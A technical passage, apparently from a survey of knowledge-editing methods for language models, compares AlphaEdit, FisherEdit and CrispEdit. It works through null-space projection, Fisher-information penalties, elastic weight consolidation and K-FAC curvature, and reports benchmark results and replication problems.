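Phi-3's efficacy was 46.4% before editing and 48.9% afterwards. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that Phi-3's merged weight matrices disrupted the procedure for locating facts. But the unedited model scored near chance on the test. Given "The capital of France is", it assigned a slightly higher probability to Berlin than to Paris, and both probabilities were below 0.02%. The prompts may not suit this model, in which case we can learn little about AlphaEdit from this result.

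Gemma-2's failure is better established. After Suresh and Hariharan corrected an error in the test's token handling, the unedited model clearly preferred Paris. After editing, CounterFact efficacy still reached only 45.3%, and specificity fell from 86.1% to 55.2%.

Gemma-2 rescales the output of each feed-forward layer before adding it to the token's vector, and Suresh and Hariharan suggest that this invalidates the assumptions behind the null-space projection. The rescaling could well interfere with writing the new fact, since AlphaEdit calculates its change as if it were added unscaled. But rescaling alone can't alter the outputs that the projection preserves, because an output that is unchanged before rescaling is also unchanged after it.

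It is also unclear how well the edited models write. CounterFact's consistency score compares a model's text about a subject with a reference text. For the edited Llama3-8B, Fang and colleagues reported a score of 32.4, while Suresh and Hariharan measured 3.4 and found the text incoherent. The unedited model also scored far below its published value, which suggests a fault in the code. Suresh and Hariharan traced part of the problem to the released text-generation function, which seems to mishandle prompts of different lengths. A standard function brought the unedited model's scores closer to the published ones, but the edited models still wrote incoherent text.

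Suresh and Hariharan couldn't determine whether the editing or another fault in the code was to blame. Either explanation is compatible with good edit scores, because efficacy, generalization and specificity all compare the probabilities of short answers. A model can score well on all three and still be unable to write a usable paragraph.

### What a proof of preservation covers

The proof behind AlphaEdit holds for an exact null space. With fewer than 14,336 sampled keys, LLaMA-3-8B has one at the edited layer. Edits confined to it can't change the output for any sampled key or any weighted sum of sampled keys, but they can change it for every other key. Each additional independent key protects more inputs and leaves one fewer direction for edits, until every possible input is protected and no edit is possible. With a large sample, the editor must therefore settle for an approximate null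 space, made up of directions that fall below a threshold. Sampling a different text, as in *Moir*, would change which directions those are.

The proof also covers only one layer with fixed inputs, while AlphaEdit usually edits five or six layers. With exact null spaces, protection would carry over from one layer to the next, because if the first edited layer's outputs are unchanged for every token of a text, the next layer receives the same keys. When the null spaces are only approximate, small changes in the lower layers alter the keys in the higher ones, which then no longer match the keys recorded from the original model.

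Even exact null spaces wouldn't protect the rest of a text that mentions an edited subject. An edit to "United Kingdom" deliberately changes the layer's output at that name. Attention carries the change to later words in the text, so their keys in the higher edited layers change too.

Combining separate edits can break the guarantee too. Sugawara and Okada consider institutions, such as hospitals, that edit their own copies of a model and then merge the updates. An update of the form DP has no effect on K₀ if PK₀ = 0. An existing merging method multiplies each update by another matrix M, and DPMK₀ is generally not zero. When they merged ten sets of 500 edits to GPT-2 XL this way, the part of the merged update outside the permitted directions had 14% of the update's total length. Efficacy was 79.7% and specificity 60.2%, compared with 97.1% and 64.4% when a single editor made all the changes.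 A merging rule matched to AlphaEdit's formula raised efficacy to 94.7% and specificity to 66.4%. Under this rule, each institution also shares a projected summary of its keys, which the server uses to weight the updates.

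## FisherEdit: weighting each parameter by its effect on predictions

Yang and colleagues designed FisherEdit to penalize each weight change according to its estimated effect on the model's final predictions. The preservation metrics in MEMIT, RoSE and AlphaEdit don't depend on how the rest of the network uses the edited layer's output.

### From KL divergence to Fisher information

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a given input, let p(y) be the original model's probability for the next token y, and q(y) the edited model's. Then

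KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is large when the edited model gives a low probability to a token that was likely before.

For small edits, a quadratic function of the weight change approximates this divergence. Let δ list all the entries of Δ, let g(y) be the gradient of log p(y) with respect to the edited weights, and let H(y) be the matrix of its second derivatives. To second order,

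log q(y) ≈ log p(y) + g(y)ᵀδ + ½δᵀH(y)δ.

Putting this into the KL formula cancels log p(y) and leaves two terms. The linear one is −Σ p(y)g(y)ᵀδ. Since p(y)g(y) is the gradient of p(y), and the probabilities always add up to one, this term is zero. For the quadratic term, H(y) equals the second derivatives of p(y) divided by p(y), minus g(y)g(y)ᵀ. The second derivatives of p(y) also add up to zero, so

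KL(p‖q) ≈ ½δᵀFδ, with F = Σ p(y)g(y)g(y)ᵀ.

Averaged over the preservation set, F is the Fisher information matrix.

For example, suppose a model has two possible answers and gives the first a probability p. If an edit shifts the log-odds of that answer by s, the divergence is about ½p(1 − p)s², where p(1 − p) is the Fisher information for the log-odds. A shift of 0.5 gives a divergence of about 0.031 when p is 0.5, but only 0.0012 when p is 0.99, because a small shift hardly changes a nearly certain prediction.

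### Elastic weight consolidation

This penalty comes from research on continual learning, which trains one network on several tasks in turn. Training on a new task usually makes the network forget the old ones. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC) as a remedy. While the network learns the new task, EWC adds

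(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

to the loss, where θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task and Fᵢ is its diagonal entry in the Fisher matrix. The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, stiffer for weights that matter more to the old task.

The justification is Bayesian, with the posterior over the weights given the old data serving as the prior for the new task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate this prior by a Gaussian centered on the old weights, whose inverse variances are the diagonal entries of F.

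One test of EWC used images of handwritten digits, with each new task created by shuffling the pixels in a different fixed order. With ordinary training, the network soon forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to every weight equally reduced the forgetting but left the network too constrained to learn the next task. With EWC, the network learned new tasks while keeping its performance on the old ones.

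### FisherEdit's objective and solution

FisherEdit puts the EWC penalty into the least-squares problem of a weight editor. For each batch, it minimizes

‖ΔK − R‖² + ‖ΔKₚ‖² + λ ΣFᵢⱼΔᵢⱼ²,

where Kₚ again holds the keys of earlier edits. The first two terms fit the new facts and protect the earlier edits, as in AlphaEdit. The last one replaces AlphaEdit's projector and isotropic penalty.

Because the Fisher penalty treats each weight separately, every row of Δ has its own solution:

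Δᵢ = RᵢKᵀ(KKᵀ + KₚKₚᵀ + λDᵢ)⁻¹.

Here Δᵢ and Rᵢ are the i-th rows of Δ and R, and Dᵢ is a diagonal matrix holding the i-th row of F. MEMIT uses one inverse for all rows. FisherEdit needs a different inverse for each of the 4,096 rows in a Llama-3-8B matrix, and each inverse would have 14,336 rows and columns. The Woodbury identity, a formula for inverting a simple matrix plus a low-rank one, reduces each problem to inverting a matrix with one row and column per edit so far. After 1,000 edits, this matrix has only 1,000 rows and columns, but it grows with every edit, and Yang and colleagues leave longer runs to future work.

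The full Fisher matrix for one of these layers would have about 3.4 quadrillion entries. FisherEdit uses only the diagonal, which has one entry for each weight. To estimate it, Yang and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss on the given answer for each of 1,000 MMLU questions, squared each gradient entry by entry, and averaged the squares across questions. This took about 18 minutes, compared with almost 11 hours for AlphaEdit's Wikipedia statistics.

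The choice of MMLU comes from *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2* (Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas, 2025), which used EWC while training a small language model on Lithuanian text. Šliogeris and colleagues write that estimating F from MMLU "asks for a theoretical justification".

### Editing results

The main test applied 975 CounterFact edits in sequential batches of up to 100.

| Model | Editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
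|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlphaEdit | 99.8% | 90.2% | 73.3% |
| | FisherEdit | 99.9% | 90.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AlphaEdit | 100.0% | 64.2% | 66.4% |
| | FisherEdit | 99.9% | 71.1% | 66.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | AlphaEdit | 99.5% | 75.8% | 72.8% |
| | FisherEdit | 99.4% | 79.5% | 73.3% |

The specificity gain on Llama nearly disappeared when Yang and colleagues repeated the test with three random orders of the edits. FisherEdit averaged 73.9% and AlphaEdit 73.8%. Generalization did differ, at 92.7% for FisherEdit and 90.2% for AlphaEdit.

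The gain in generalization on Qwen depends less on the settings. AlphaEdit's generalization on Qwen never exceeded 65.8% at strengths from 0.001 to 1.

The isotropic control from the previous section runs FisherEdit on Llama with every entry of F set to one, which helps isolate what F contributes. Generalization stayed the same, so the Fisher weights don't seem to explain FisherEdit's lead over AlphaEdit on paraphrases with Llama. Specificity fell from 75.7% to 72.2%. Some of this drop could come from a change in overall strength, because λ stayed fixed and the squared gradients in F may not average one.

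A more selective test avoids most of that problem. Yang and colleagues replaced only the largest 1% of entries in each layer with the layer's median. This removed at most 17% of the total penalty weight in the first edited layer, but specificity fell by 1.65 points, almost half the drop with the isotropic penalty. The pattern of large entries therefore appears to protect neighboring facts.

FisherEdit's largest gain in specificity came on Ripple, a benchmark that also tests other facts about the edited subject. With the Olmo model, FisherEdit scored 42.3% and AlphaEdit 33.4%. In one example, the edit changed John Masly's occupation from researcher to unemployed. The FisherEdit model gave the new occupation and still gave his gender as male, while the AlphaEdit model answered "unknown" to both questions. Even with FisherEdit, the edited model preferred the wrong answer on more than half of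 the prompts whose answers should not have changed.

### Tests beyond the edited facts

Yang and colleagues also tested the edited Llama model on programming (HumanEval), instruction following (IFEval), science questions (ARC and GPQA) and commonsense reasoning (WinoGrande). FisherEdit's scores stayed stable on all of them, while AlphaEdit's dropped noticeably on HumanEval and GPQA. The researchers also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, where a lower value means the model predicts the text better. Perplexity rose from 10.8 after 200 edits to 11.1 after 1,000 with FisherEdit, a smaller increase than with AlphaEdit.

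These tests do not include MMLU, the benchmark used to compute FisherEdit's F. ARC and GPQA are still similar to MMLU, since both consist of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The programming and instruction-following scores are better evidence that the protection extends beyond the calibration data. Šliogeris and colleagues did test on MMLU and pointed out the overlap.

Another experiment measured how far edits moved the model's internal vectors on EVOKE, a benchmark with prompts about nearby facts. FisherEdit moved the vectors clearly less than AlphaEdit did in Olmo's first edited layer, but the difference was smaller by the last edited layer. Yang and colleagues attribute the smaller difference to the edits in earlier layers, which change the inputs to later ones.

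The number of calibration questions made little difference. Specificity on Llama was 74.2% with 50 questions, 75.1% with 1,000, and 74.7% with 2,000. All of these questions came from MMLU, so the experiment shows only that a small sample of MMLU is enough to estimate F for MMLU. F could be different for conversations or computer code.

### Weights that matter jointly

The diagonal of F measures how much predictions change when one weight changes and the others stay fixed, but an edit changes many weights together. Suppose a prediction depends only on the sum of two weights, w₁ + w₂, and the Fisher information for the sum is 1. Then all four entries of F are 1.

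| Change in (w₁, w₂) | Change in the sum | δᵀFδ, full F | δᵀFδ, diagonal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The diagonal assigns the same penalty to a harmless change and a harmful one. It overestimates the effect on predictions when weight changes cancel and underestimates it when they add up. With n weights instead of two, it can underestimate the effect by up to a factor of n.

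The diagonal metric ignores interactions between weights, so it is likely to underestimate an edit's effect on closely related subjects. For a single edit under this metric, the change in weight (i, j) is proportional to kⱼ/Fᵢⱼ, so its contribution to output i at the edited key is proportional to kⱼ²/Fᵢⱼ. This is never negative, which means all the contributions push the output in the same direction. They mostly add up for the similar keys of closely related subjects too.

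The covariance metric doesn't have this problem, because C records which entries of the key occur together. FisherEdit lacks that information but accounts for how the output affects predictions. When only one token matters, the gradient for weight (i, j) is the j-th entry of the key times the i-th entry of the output gradient. Fᵢⱼ is then the average of the square of that product, which doesn't measure how one key entry varies with another.

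The error also depends on the coordinates used to describe the weights. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) explains that the full Fisher measure of a change is the same in any coordinates. The diagonal approximation changes with the coordinates. In the example, it would be exact if the coordinates were the sum and the difference of the two weights.

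de Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning through Control Minimization*, measured the loss of information in a digit-classifying network small enough to compute the full matrix. On a similarity scale where 1 means proportional, the diagonal scored about 0.09 against the full Fisher matrix, and the identity matrix about 0.01. When the network went on to learn new digits, EWC with the diagonal forgot more than EWC with the full matrix, but less than training without any penalty.

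A poor approximation of the Fisher can still help. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) replaced the diagonal Fisher in EWC with a cruder substitute, the running average of squared gradients that common training algorithms already store. The substitute worked slightly better than the usual estimate, and both worked significantly better than weighting all parameters equally.

### Given answers instead of the model's own predictions

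The formula for F averages over all the answers the model might give, weighting each by the probability the model assigns it. FisherEdit uses only the answer that MMLU lists as correct. This version is known as the empirical Fisher, though *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) calls that name misleading. The listed answers don't come from the model's predictions, so averaging over more of them won't necessarily bring the estimate closer to the true F.

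In the two-answer example, the true Fisher information is 0.0099 whether the model gives the correct answer a probability p of 0.99 or 0.01. The empirical version is the squared gradient for the correct answer, (1 − p)², which is 0.0001 in the first case and 0.98 in the second. A question the model confidently gets wrong therefore counts almost 10,000 times as much as one it confidently gets right. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers about 30% of MMLU questions incorrectly, so these questions may well dominate FisherEdit's estimate.

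*Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) identifies the same weakness in image classifiers. Once training has made a classifier confident, its gradients nearly vanish, so EWC underestimates the importance of the weights that produce its correct answers.

Wiest (2026) shows in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* that the empirical Fisher penalty is, to first order, the average squared change in the loss on each listed answer. Keeping this penalty small isn't the same as preserving the model's predictions, since probability can move between two wrong answers without changing the loss on the right one.

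Wiest also measured how much mislabeled examples can distort the estimate. In a small network trained with 5% of the labels flipped, the mislabeled examples supplied 78% of the total importance. Rescaling each example by the size of its output gradient reduced their share to about 5%. In continual learning, this rescaling improved accuracy on an image benchmark by two percentage points but made little difference on a language benchmark.

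Using the empirical Fisher instead of the exact one may reduce accuracy only slightly. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) compared several estimates in EWC on a sequence of image tasks. Accuracy was 84.9% with an exact diagonal, 83.3% with the empirical one, and 69.5% without EWC. The best value of λ also differed between estimates, sometimes by orders of magnitude, so a value tuned for one may not suit another.

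An editor could avoid the problem by drawing one answer per question from the model's own probabilities. Kunstner and colleagues point out that this gives an unbiased estimate of F for the same amount of computation.

### Large changes and long runs

The quadratic formula is accurate only near the original weights. In the earlier example, the model gives an answer a probability of 0.99. If an edit lowers the log-odds by 6, the probability falls to about 0.20, so the model now prefers the other answer. The formula gives a KL divergence of 0.18, but the true value is 1.55, almost nine times as large. The model's confidence in its original answer can thus make the metric small even for an edit that overturns that answer.

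Sequential editing makes this worse because small updates can add up to a large one. EWC penalizes the total distance from the old weights, while FisherEdit penalizes each batch's update separately. If ten batches each moved a weight by one unit in the same direction, FisherEdit's penalties would add up to 10F, whereas a penalty on the total distance would be 100F. The term that protects earlier edits probably prevents much of this repetition, but it contains only the keys of edited facts.

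F also changes during editing. Yang and colleagues estimated it again after 1,000 edits to Llama, using the same MMLU questions. The rank correlation between the old and new entries was 0.86 to 0.90, depending on the layer, and about three quarters of the weights in the top 10% stayed there. The ranking of the weights is therefore fairly stable over 1,000 edits. The quadratic formula may still be inaccurate for the total change, because that change depends on how predictions respond between the old weights and the new ones.

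Updating F after every batch lowered specificity slightly, from 75.7% to about 75%. However, this variant computed the new values from the prompts it had just edited rather than from MMLU, so it gradually changed the preservation set as well as refreshing the estimate. The result therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from refreshing F on the original MMLU questions.

### What the metric makes cheap

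FisherEdit makes large changes cheap for weights with small gradients on the calibration questions. A gradient can be small for several reasons:

- the weight's key entry is rarely active on those questions;
- the output it feeds into hardly affects the listed answer;
- the model already gives that answer with near certainty.

Only the second of these suggests that the weight has little influence on predictions, and even then only for the questions in the sample.

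By this measure, changing most weights has little effect on predictions. In the first edited layer of Qwen, the 1% of weights with the largest measured effects account for 52.6% of the total, so changing an average weight in that group has about 110 times the effect of an equal change to an average weight outside it. The ratio is about 20 in Llama.

F does not protect weights that serve only behaviors absent from MMLU. These could include weights for writing long texts, holding a conversation in another language or refusing an unsafe request. MMLU answers are single letters, so if the loss covers only the answer, the gradients reflect how the model chooses a letter, not how it would explain its choice. Many weights serve several behaviors at once, which may be why the programming scores held up.

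In an experiment by Šliogeris and colleagues, this gap was useful. They computed F from English MMLU questions and then trained the model on Lithuanian. At suitable strengths, the penalty preserved the model's English abilities, including its arithmetic, while its Lithuanian improved on five of seven benchmarks. The penalty left the model's Lithuanian free to change, as the training required. In an editor that used the same penalty, an update about a prime minister could damage the model's Lithuanian.

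Even a weight with a low F on the right data may matter. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network to play a single Atari game, then added random noise to its weights. Noise concentrated on weights with low Fisher values did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the diagonal was informative. But noise confined to directions that should have had no effect according to F did as much harm as noise concentrated on weights with low Fisher values. They concluded that their method was "over-confident about certain parameters being unimportant".

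## CrispEdit: confining edits to directions of low loss curvature

FisherEdit treats each weight separately, so it can miss damage caused by several weights changing together. CrispEdit uses an approximation that captures many of these joint effects. Like AlphaEdit, it confines the edit to certain directions, but it chooses directions in which the model's predictions change little.

Ikram and colleagues start from a constrained problem:

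minimize L_edit(θ) subject to d(L_cap(θ), L_cap(θ₀)) ≤ ε.

θ₀ and θ are the weights before and after editing. L_edit is the loss on the new answers, which is low when the model gives them a high probability. L_cap is the loss on the preservation set, also called the capability set. The function d measures the distance between the old and new behavior, and ε is the largest distance allowed.

CrispEdit fine-tunes the weights on the edit prompts by gradient descent and removes the part of each gradient that would disturb behavior on the capability set. Unlike ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which compute an update from keys and target values, it doesn't need to identify a subject or choose a target value. It measures the curvature of the capability loss once and reuses it for later edits. Adding the capability loss to the training objective as a penalty would be simpler, but the editor would have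 to process the capability set throughout training, and that set is usually much larger than the set of edits.

### From the Hessian to the Gauss-Newton matrix

Let δ = θ − θ₀ be the change in the weights. To second order, the change in the capability loss is

L_cap(θ) − L_cap(θ₀) ≈ ∇L_capᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ,

where ∇L_cap is the gradient at the old weights and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. If the old weights are at a minimum of the loss, the gradient is zero and only the quadratic term remains. The eigenvectors of H with small eigenvalues are then the directions in which the loss barely rises.

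Developers rarely train language models to a minimum. The capability set is also only a stand-in for the training data, so a minimum of the training loss needn't be a minimum of L_cap. Away from a minimum, the gradient term dominates for small edits. H can also have negative eigenvalues there, in which case δᵀHδ no longer works as a penalty.

Ikram and colleagues avoid both problems by choosing a different distance. Let z₀ and z be the network's outputs before and after the edit, and ℓ the loss as a function of those outputs. The Bregman divergence is

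D = ℓ(z) − ℓ(z₀) − ∇ℓ(z₀)ᵀ(z − z₀),

the gap between the new loss and a straight-line extrapolation from the old one. Its gradient with respect to the weights is Jᵀ(∇ℓ(z) − ∇ℓ(z₀)), where J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. At the old weights z equals z₀, so this gradient is zero however well or badly the model is trained.

Differentiating once more gives two terms. One is JᵀSJ, where S holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The other contains the second derivatives of the network multiplied by ∇ℓ(z) − ∇ℓ(z₀), so it is zero at the old weights. The divergence averaged over the capability set is therefore about ½δᵀFδ, where F is the average of JᵀSJ, known as the Gauss-Newton matrix. F has no negative eigenvalues because the usual losses are convex in the outputs.

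Research on influence functions, which estimate how individual training examples affect a model, had already used the same device. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) used a Bregman divergence to handle networks that had not converged, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used the resulting Gauss-Newton matrix.

A language model's outputs are logits, the scores it converts into probabilities. Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026) show in *CurvDelta* that, for these outputs, the divergence is the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. F is the Fisher information matrix from the previous section, and the formula does not use the correct answers in the capability set.

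CrispEdit's constraint thus protects the model's predictions, which isn't quite the same as protecting its loss. Suppose the model gives the correct one of two answers a probability of 0.7, and an edit lowers that answer's log-odds by 0.1. The loss rises by about 0.031, but the divergence is only about 0.001 because it leaves out the linear part of the change in loss. The linear parts can cancel over many examples. If the answer given a probability of 0.7 is correct in 70% of such cases, the loss rises by about 0.03 in those and falls by about 0.07 in the other 30%, so the changes nearly cancel on average. The linear parts don't cancel if the model is systematically over- or underconfident on the capability set.

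### K-FAC

The full F is too large to compute for a language model, so CrispEdit uses K-FAC, an approximation that treats each layer separately. Martens and Grosse introduced K-FAC in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (2015) to speed up training.

The gradient for a single token is gkᵀ, the output gradient g times the key k. Each entry of F corresponds to a pair of weights, so it is the average of a product of two entries of k and two entries of g. K-FAC approximates this as the average product of the two key entries times the average product of the two gradient entries. It therefore needs only the key covariance matrix C and the matching matrix G for the gradients, which together have about 222 million entries for one of the LLaMA-3-8B matrices.

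Unlike FisherEdit's diagonal, K-FAC keeps information about which key entries occur together. In the earlier example, where a prediction depended only on the sum of two weights, K-FAC recovers the full matrix exactly if both weights feed the same output and their key entries are always equal. K-FAC also usually computes its gradients using answers sampled from the model's own predictions, as *Under the Influence* (2026) explains, so it estimates the true Fisher information rather than the empirical version.

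K-FAC assumes that keys and gradients are statistically independent, which *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out is false in practice. A refinement, EK-FAC, keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but measures the curvature along each one in a second pass over the data. In the two-input example from the section on regularizers, K-FAC gave the same edit as the covariance because it did not capture the model's greater sensitivity on rare inputs. EK-FAC would recover the true F there. Neither method accounts for interactions between layers.

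### Rotate, mask, rotate back

Every eigenvector of the K-FAC matrix combines an eigenvector of C, a direction of the input, with an eigenvector of G, a direction of the output. Its curvature is the product of the two eigenvalues. CrispEdit sorts these products and protects the largest ones until they make up a share γ of the total. At each training step it then does the following:

1. It rotates the gradient Q of the edit loss into the eigenvector coordinates by computing U_GᵀQU_C, where the columns of U_G and U_C are the eigenvectors of G and C.
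2. It sets every entry to zero whose product of eigenvalues is above the cutoff.
3. It rotates the result back and passes it to the optimizer.

This takes a few multiplications with the small matrices. A projector written out in full would be as large as F.

For a small example, take a layer with two inputs and two outputs whose eigenvectors lie along the coordinate axes. One input direction is common in the text, with an eigenvalue of 100, and the other is rare, with an eigenvalue of 1. The predictions react strongly to one output direction, with an eigenvalue of 10, and hardly at all to the other, with an eigenvalue of 0.01. The four weights have these curvatures:

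| | Common input | Rare input |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive output | 1,000 | 10 |
| Insensitive output | 1 | 0.01 |

The weight from the common input to the sensitive output accounts for 98.9% of the total, so at γ = 0.9 CrispEdit blocks only that weight. At γ = 0.99 it also blocks the weight from the rare input to the sensitive output. A covariance projector that rules out the common direction would block both weights from the common input, including one that hardly affects the predictions.

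The output-side matrix matters in CrispEdit because the method specifies only the new answer, whereas the matrix cancels when an editor fixes the layer's whole output in advance.

Xiao and colleagues point out that CrispEdit's optimizer, Adam, moves the update out of the permitted directions because it divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of its size. Suppose the permitted direction for two weights is (10, 1) and the protected one is (−1, 10). Adam turns a projected gradient of (10, 1) into a first step proportional to (1, 1), whose component along the protected direction is about four fifths as large as its component along the permitted one.

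Xiao and colleagues' method, CurvDelta, closes this gap by projecting the weight change itself. They tested the difference by making a Llama model with 3 billion parameters forget facts about invented authors. With the same permitted directions, projecting the weight change improved both forgetting and general performance compared with projecting the gradient before Adam. CrispEdit therefore constrains the weight change less tightly in practice than its formula implies.

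### AlphaEdit as a special case

Ikram and colleagues prove that, for the same layer and the same sample, AlphaEdit's exact null space lies inside that of the Gauss-Newton matrix. Suppose Δk = 0 for every sampled key. Then the layer's output stays the same on the sample, and so do the model's logits, since no other weights have changed. So Jδ = 0 for every sampled input. The penalty δᵀFδ is the average of (Jδ)ᵀS(Jδ), so it is also zero. Because F has no negative eigenvalues, a zero penalty implies Fδ = 0.

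The reverse doesn't always hold, because a change in this layer's output may not affect later layers. Ikram and colleagues conclude that AlphaEdit searches a smaller space than necessary and that this explains its worse results.

But Yang and colleagues found that the projector AlphaEdit uses in practice hardly restricts anything, and Liu and colleagues argue in the RoSE paper that edits already lie in the permitted space without it. These claims and the proof can both be right, because the proof is about exact null spaces and AlphaEdit uses a threshold.

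The exact null spaces may not differ in a real model. If moving the layer's output in any direction changes the predictions at least slightly, then Jδ is zero only when Δk is zero, and the two spaces coincide. With enough varied text, both contain only the zero vector. Any advantage of CrispEdit would therefore come from directions that change the predictions only slightly, which the proof doesn't cover.

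In practice, CrispEdit may well be the stricter method. It protects directions that carry 70% to 90% of the estimated curvature in the main tests, while the directions AlphaEdit blocks probably carry less than 30% of the text's activity. Ikram and colleagues write that AlphaEdit has to loosen its threshold so much that its null space becomes a poor approximation, which improves the edits but damages other abilities. That explains AlphaEdit's losses better than the idea that its null space is too small.

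### Comparing the metrics on a small network

The cleanest comparison of curvature and covariance comes from LeNet-5, an image classifier small enough for Ikram and colleagues to compute the full Hessian. They trained it to 99% accuracy on handwritten digits from MNIST, which served as the capability set, and then edited it by training it further on clothing images from Fashion-MNIST.

During the second stage, CrispEdit projected the gradients away from the high-curvature directions, estimated with the Hessian, the Gauss-Newton matrix, K-FAC or EK-FAC. Another variant used the covariance of the layer inputs, as in the continual-learning method Adam-NSCL. γ ranged from about 0.2 to 0.9999999, and the projector was recomputed whenever the weights had changed by more than 25%.

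The Hessian gave a good trade-off between accuracy on clothing and on digits, and the Gauss-Newton matrix came close to it. K-FAC and EK-FAC followed the Gauss-Newton results reasonably well. The covariance did clearly worse. Since the training procedure was otherwise the same, this is good evidence that the choice of metric matters, at least in a small classifier.

The digits experiment is weaker evidence for the Bregman divergence. A network with 99% accuracy on digits is probably close to a minimum of its loss on digits, where the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix should nearly agree anyway. The divergence is meant for models that are further from a minimum.

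### Three thousand edits to a language model

In their main test, Ikram and colleagues applied 3,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. CrispEdit estimated curvature from Wikipedia text and changed the second feed-forward matrix in layers 19 to 23. The table shows reliability (another name for efficacy) under the WILD protocol, in which the model writes its own answer and another language model grades it. In the question-answering context, the prompt begins with an instruction to answer the question.

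| Editor | Reliability, with instruction | Reliability, question only | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 2.9 | 69.3 | 73.5 |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 57.4 | 67.9 | 76.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 48.1 | 47.7 | 45.5 |
| LocBF-FT | 69.5 | 25.2 | 70.1 | 75.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 46.8 | 9.9 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| Adam-NSCL | 16.6 | 1.9 | 29.6 | 39.5 |
| MEMIT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

CrispEdit wrote the most facts into the model and preserved its arithmetic ability. Each benchmark score comes from 200 questions, so CrispEdit's 2.5-point gain on GSM8K is within chance, but AlphaEdit's 28-point loss is too large to be explained that way. CrispEdit took about four minutes, compared with more than seven hours for AlphaEdit.

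These scores don't isolate the effect of the metric, because the editors also differ in their optimizers and in the layers they change. The choice of layers can matter a lot. LocBF-FT, which is ordinary fine-tuning of a single, carefully chosen layer with no preservation metric, preserved GSM8K and IFEval scores as well as CrispEdit did. But it wrote fewer facts, especially at larger scale. After 10,000 edits, its reliability with the instruction was 53.5, compared with 77.4 for CrispEdit.

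Plain fine-tuning is a better control, since Ikram and colleagues use it as the version of CrispEdit without a projection. Adding the projection raised both reliability and GSM8K by more than 25 points. A constraint on editing can raise reliability because a damaged model often can't write a usable answer even when it has learned the fact. Asked about a singer's voice type, the Adam-NSCL model began with the new answer and then kept repeating its ending. When the test supplied the earlier words of the correct answer, Adam-NSCL's reliability was 98.8.

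CrispEdit's lead over AlphaEdit also depends on the prompt. Without the instruction, AlphaEdit scored higher on CounterFact (50.5 to 38.4) and on a third collection, WikiBigEdit (73.9 to 28.4).

CrispEdit preserved arithmetic and instruction following better than AlphaEdit, but it damaged facts close to the edited ones more. CounterFact specificity was 89.4 before editing, 69.1 after AlphaEdit and 55.2 after CrispEdit. The paper reports specificity only in an appendix.

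Ikram and colleagues report that CrispEdit reduces general abilities by less than 1% on average. That fits the LLaMA results but not those for Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct. After 3,000 ZsRE edits, that model's average over the five general benchmarks fell from 54.2 to 47.5. Its GSM8K score held steady, but its IFEval score dropped from 48.3 to 32.8.

A sequential version, CrispEdit-Seq, adds the curvature of each batch of edits to the running averages for C and G, so that later batches also avoid disturbing earlier ones. With batches of 100 on LLaMA, it reached a reliability of 71.1 with the instruction and 72.8 without it, and the GSM8K score stayed at 74.0. When Ikram and colleagues computed the curvature from the answers alone, rather than from the whole prompt and the answer, reliability fell to 12, even with batches of 500. They don't know why, but suspect the cause is K-FAC's assumption that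 tokens are independent.

### Sample size and threshold

CrispEdit needs little preservation text. With γ at 0.9 on ZsRE, 10 samples raised the GSM8K score only from 50.0 to 57.5, but 50 samples raised it to 74.0. Using more than 50 did not improve it further. Reliability peaked at 78.4 with 500 samples and fell to 69.9 with 100,000, perhaps because more text reveals some curvature in more directions, which leaves fewer directions available for the edit.

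The threshold matters more. This table gives reliability with the instruction, followed by GSM8K.

| Share of curvature protected (γ) | ZsRE edits | CounterFact edits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 77.4 / 77.5 | 45.5 / 43.5 |
| 0.7 | 80.5 / 76.0 | 75.7 / 72.5 |
| 0.9 | 71.2 / 73.0 | 79.4 / 76.5 |
| 0.99 | 37.8 / 73.0 | 51.6 / 76.5 |

Ikram and colleagues describe CrispEdit as robust to γ, which is mostly true for general abilities. But protecting half of the curvature was not enough for the CounterFact edits, perhaps because the model needs larger changes to accept false answers.

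The main results use the best threshold for each collection, 0.7 for ZsRE and 0.9 for CounterFact. With 0.9 for both, CrispEdit's reliability on ZsRE would be 71.2, about the same as AlphaEdit's 70.1, but CrispEdit would keep its advantage on GSM8K.

None of these tests shows whether low curvature is what makes the permitted directions safe, since any restriction might limit the damage. Xiao and colleagues tested this in their experiments on forgetting by comparing low-curvature directions with the same number of high-curvature or random ones. At the highest learning rate, both alternatives reduced the model's general performance, yet the model still forgot less than it did with the low-curvature directions. The benefit of using low-curvature directions therefore doesn't come only from limiting how many directions are allowed.

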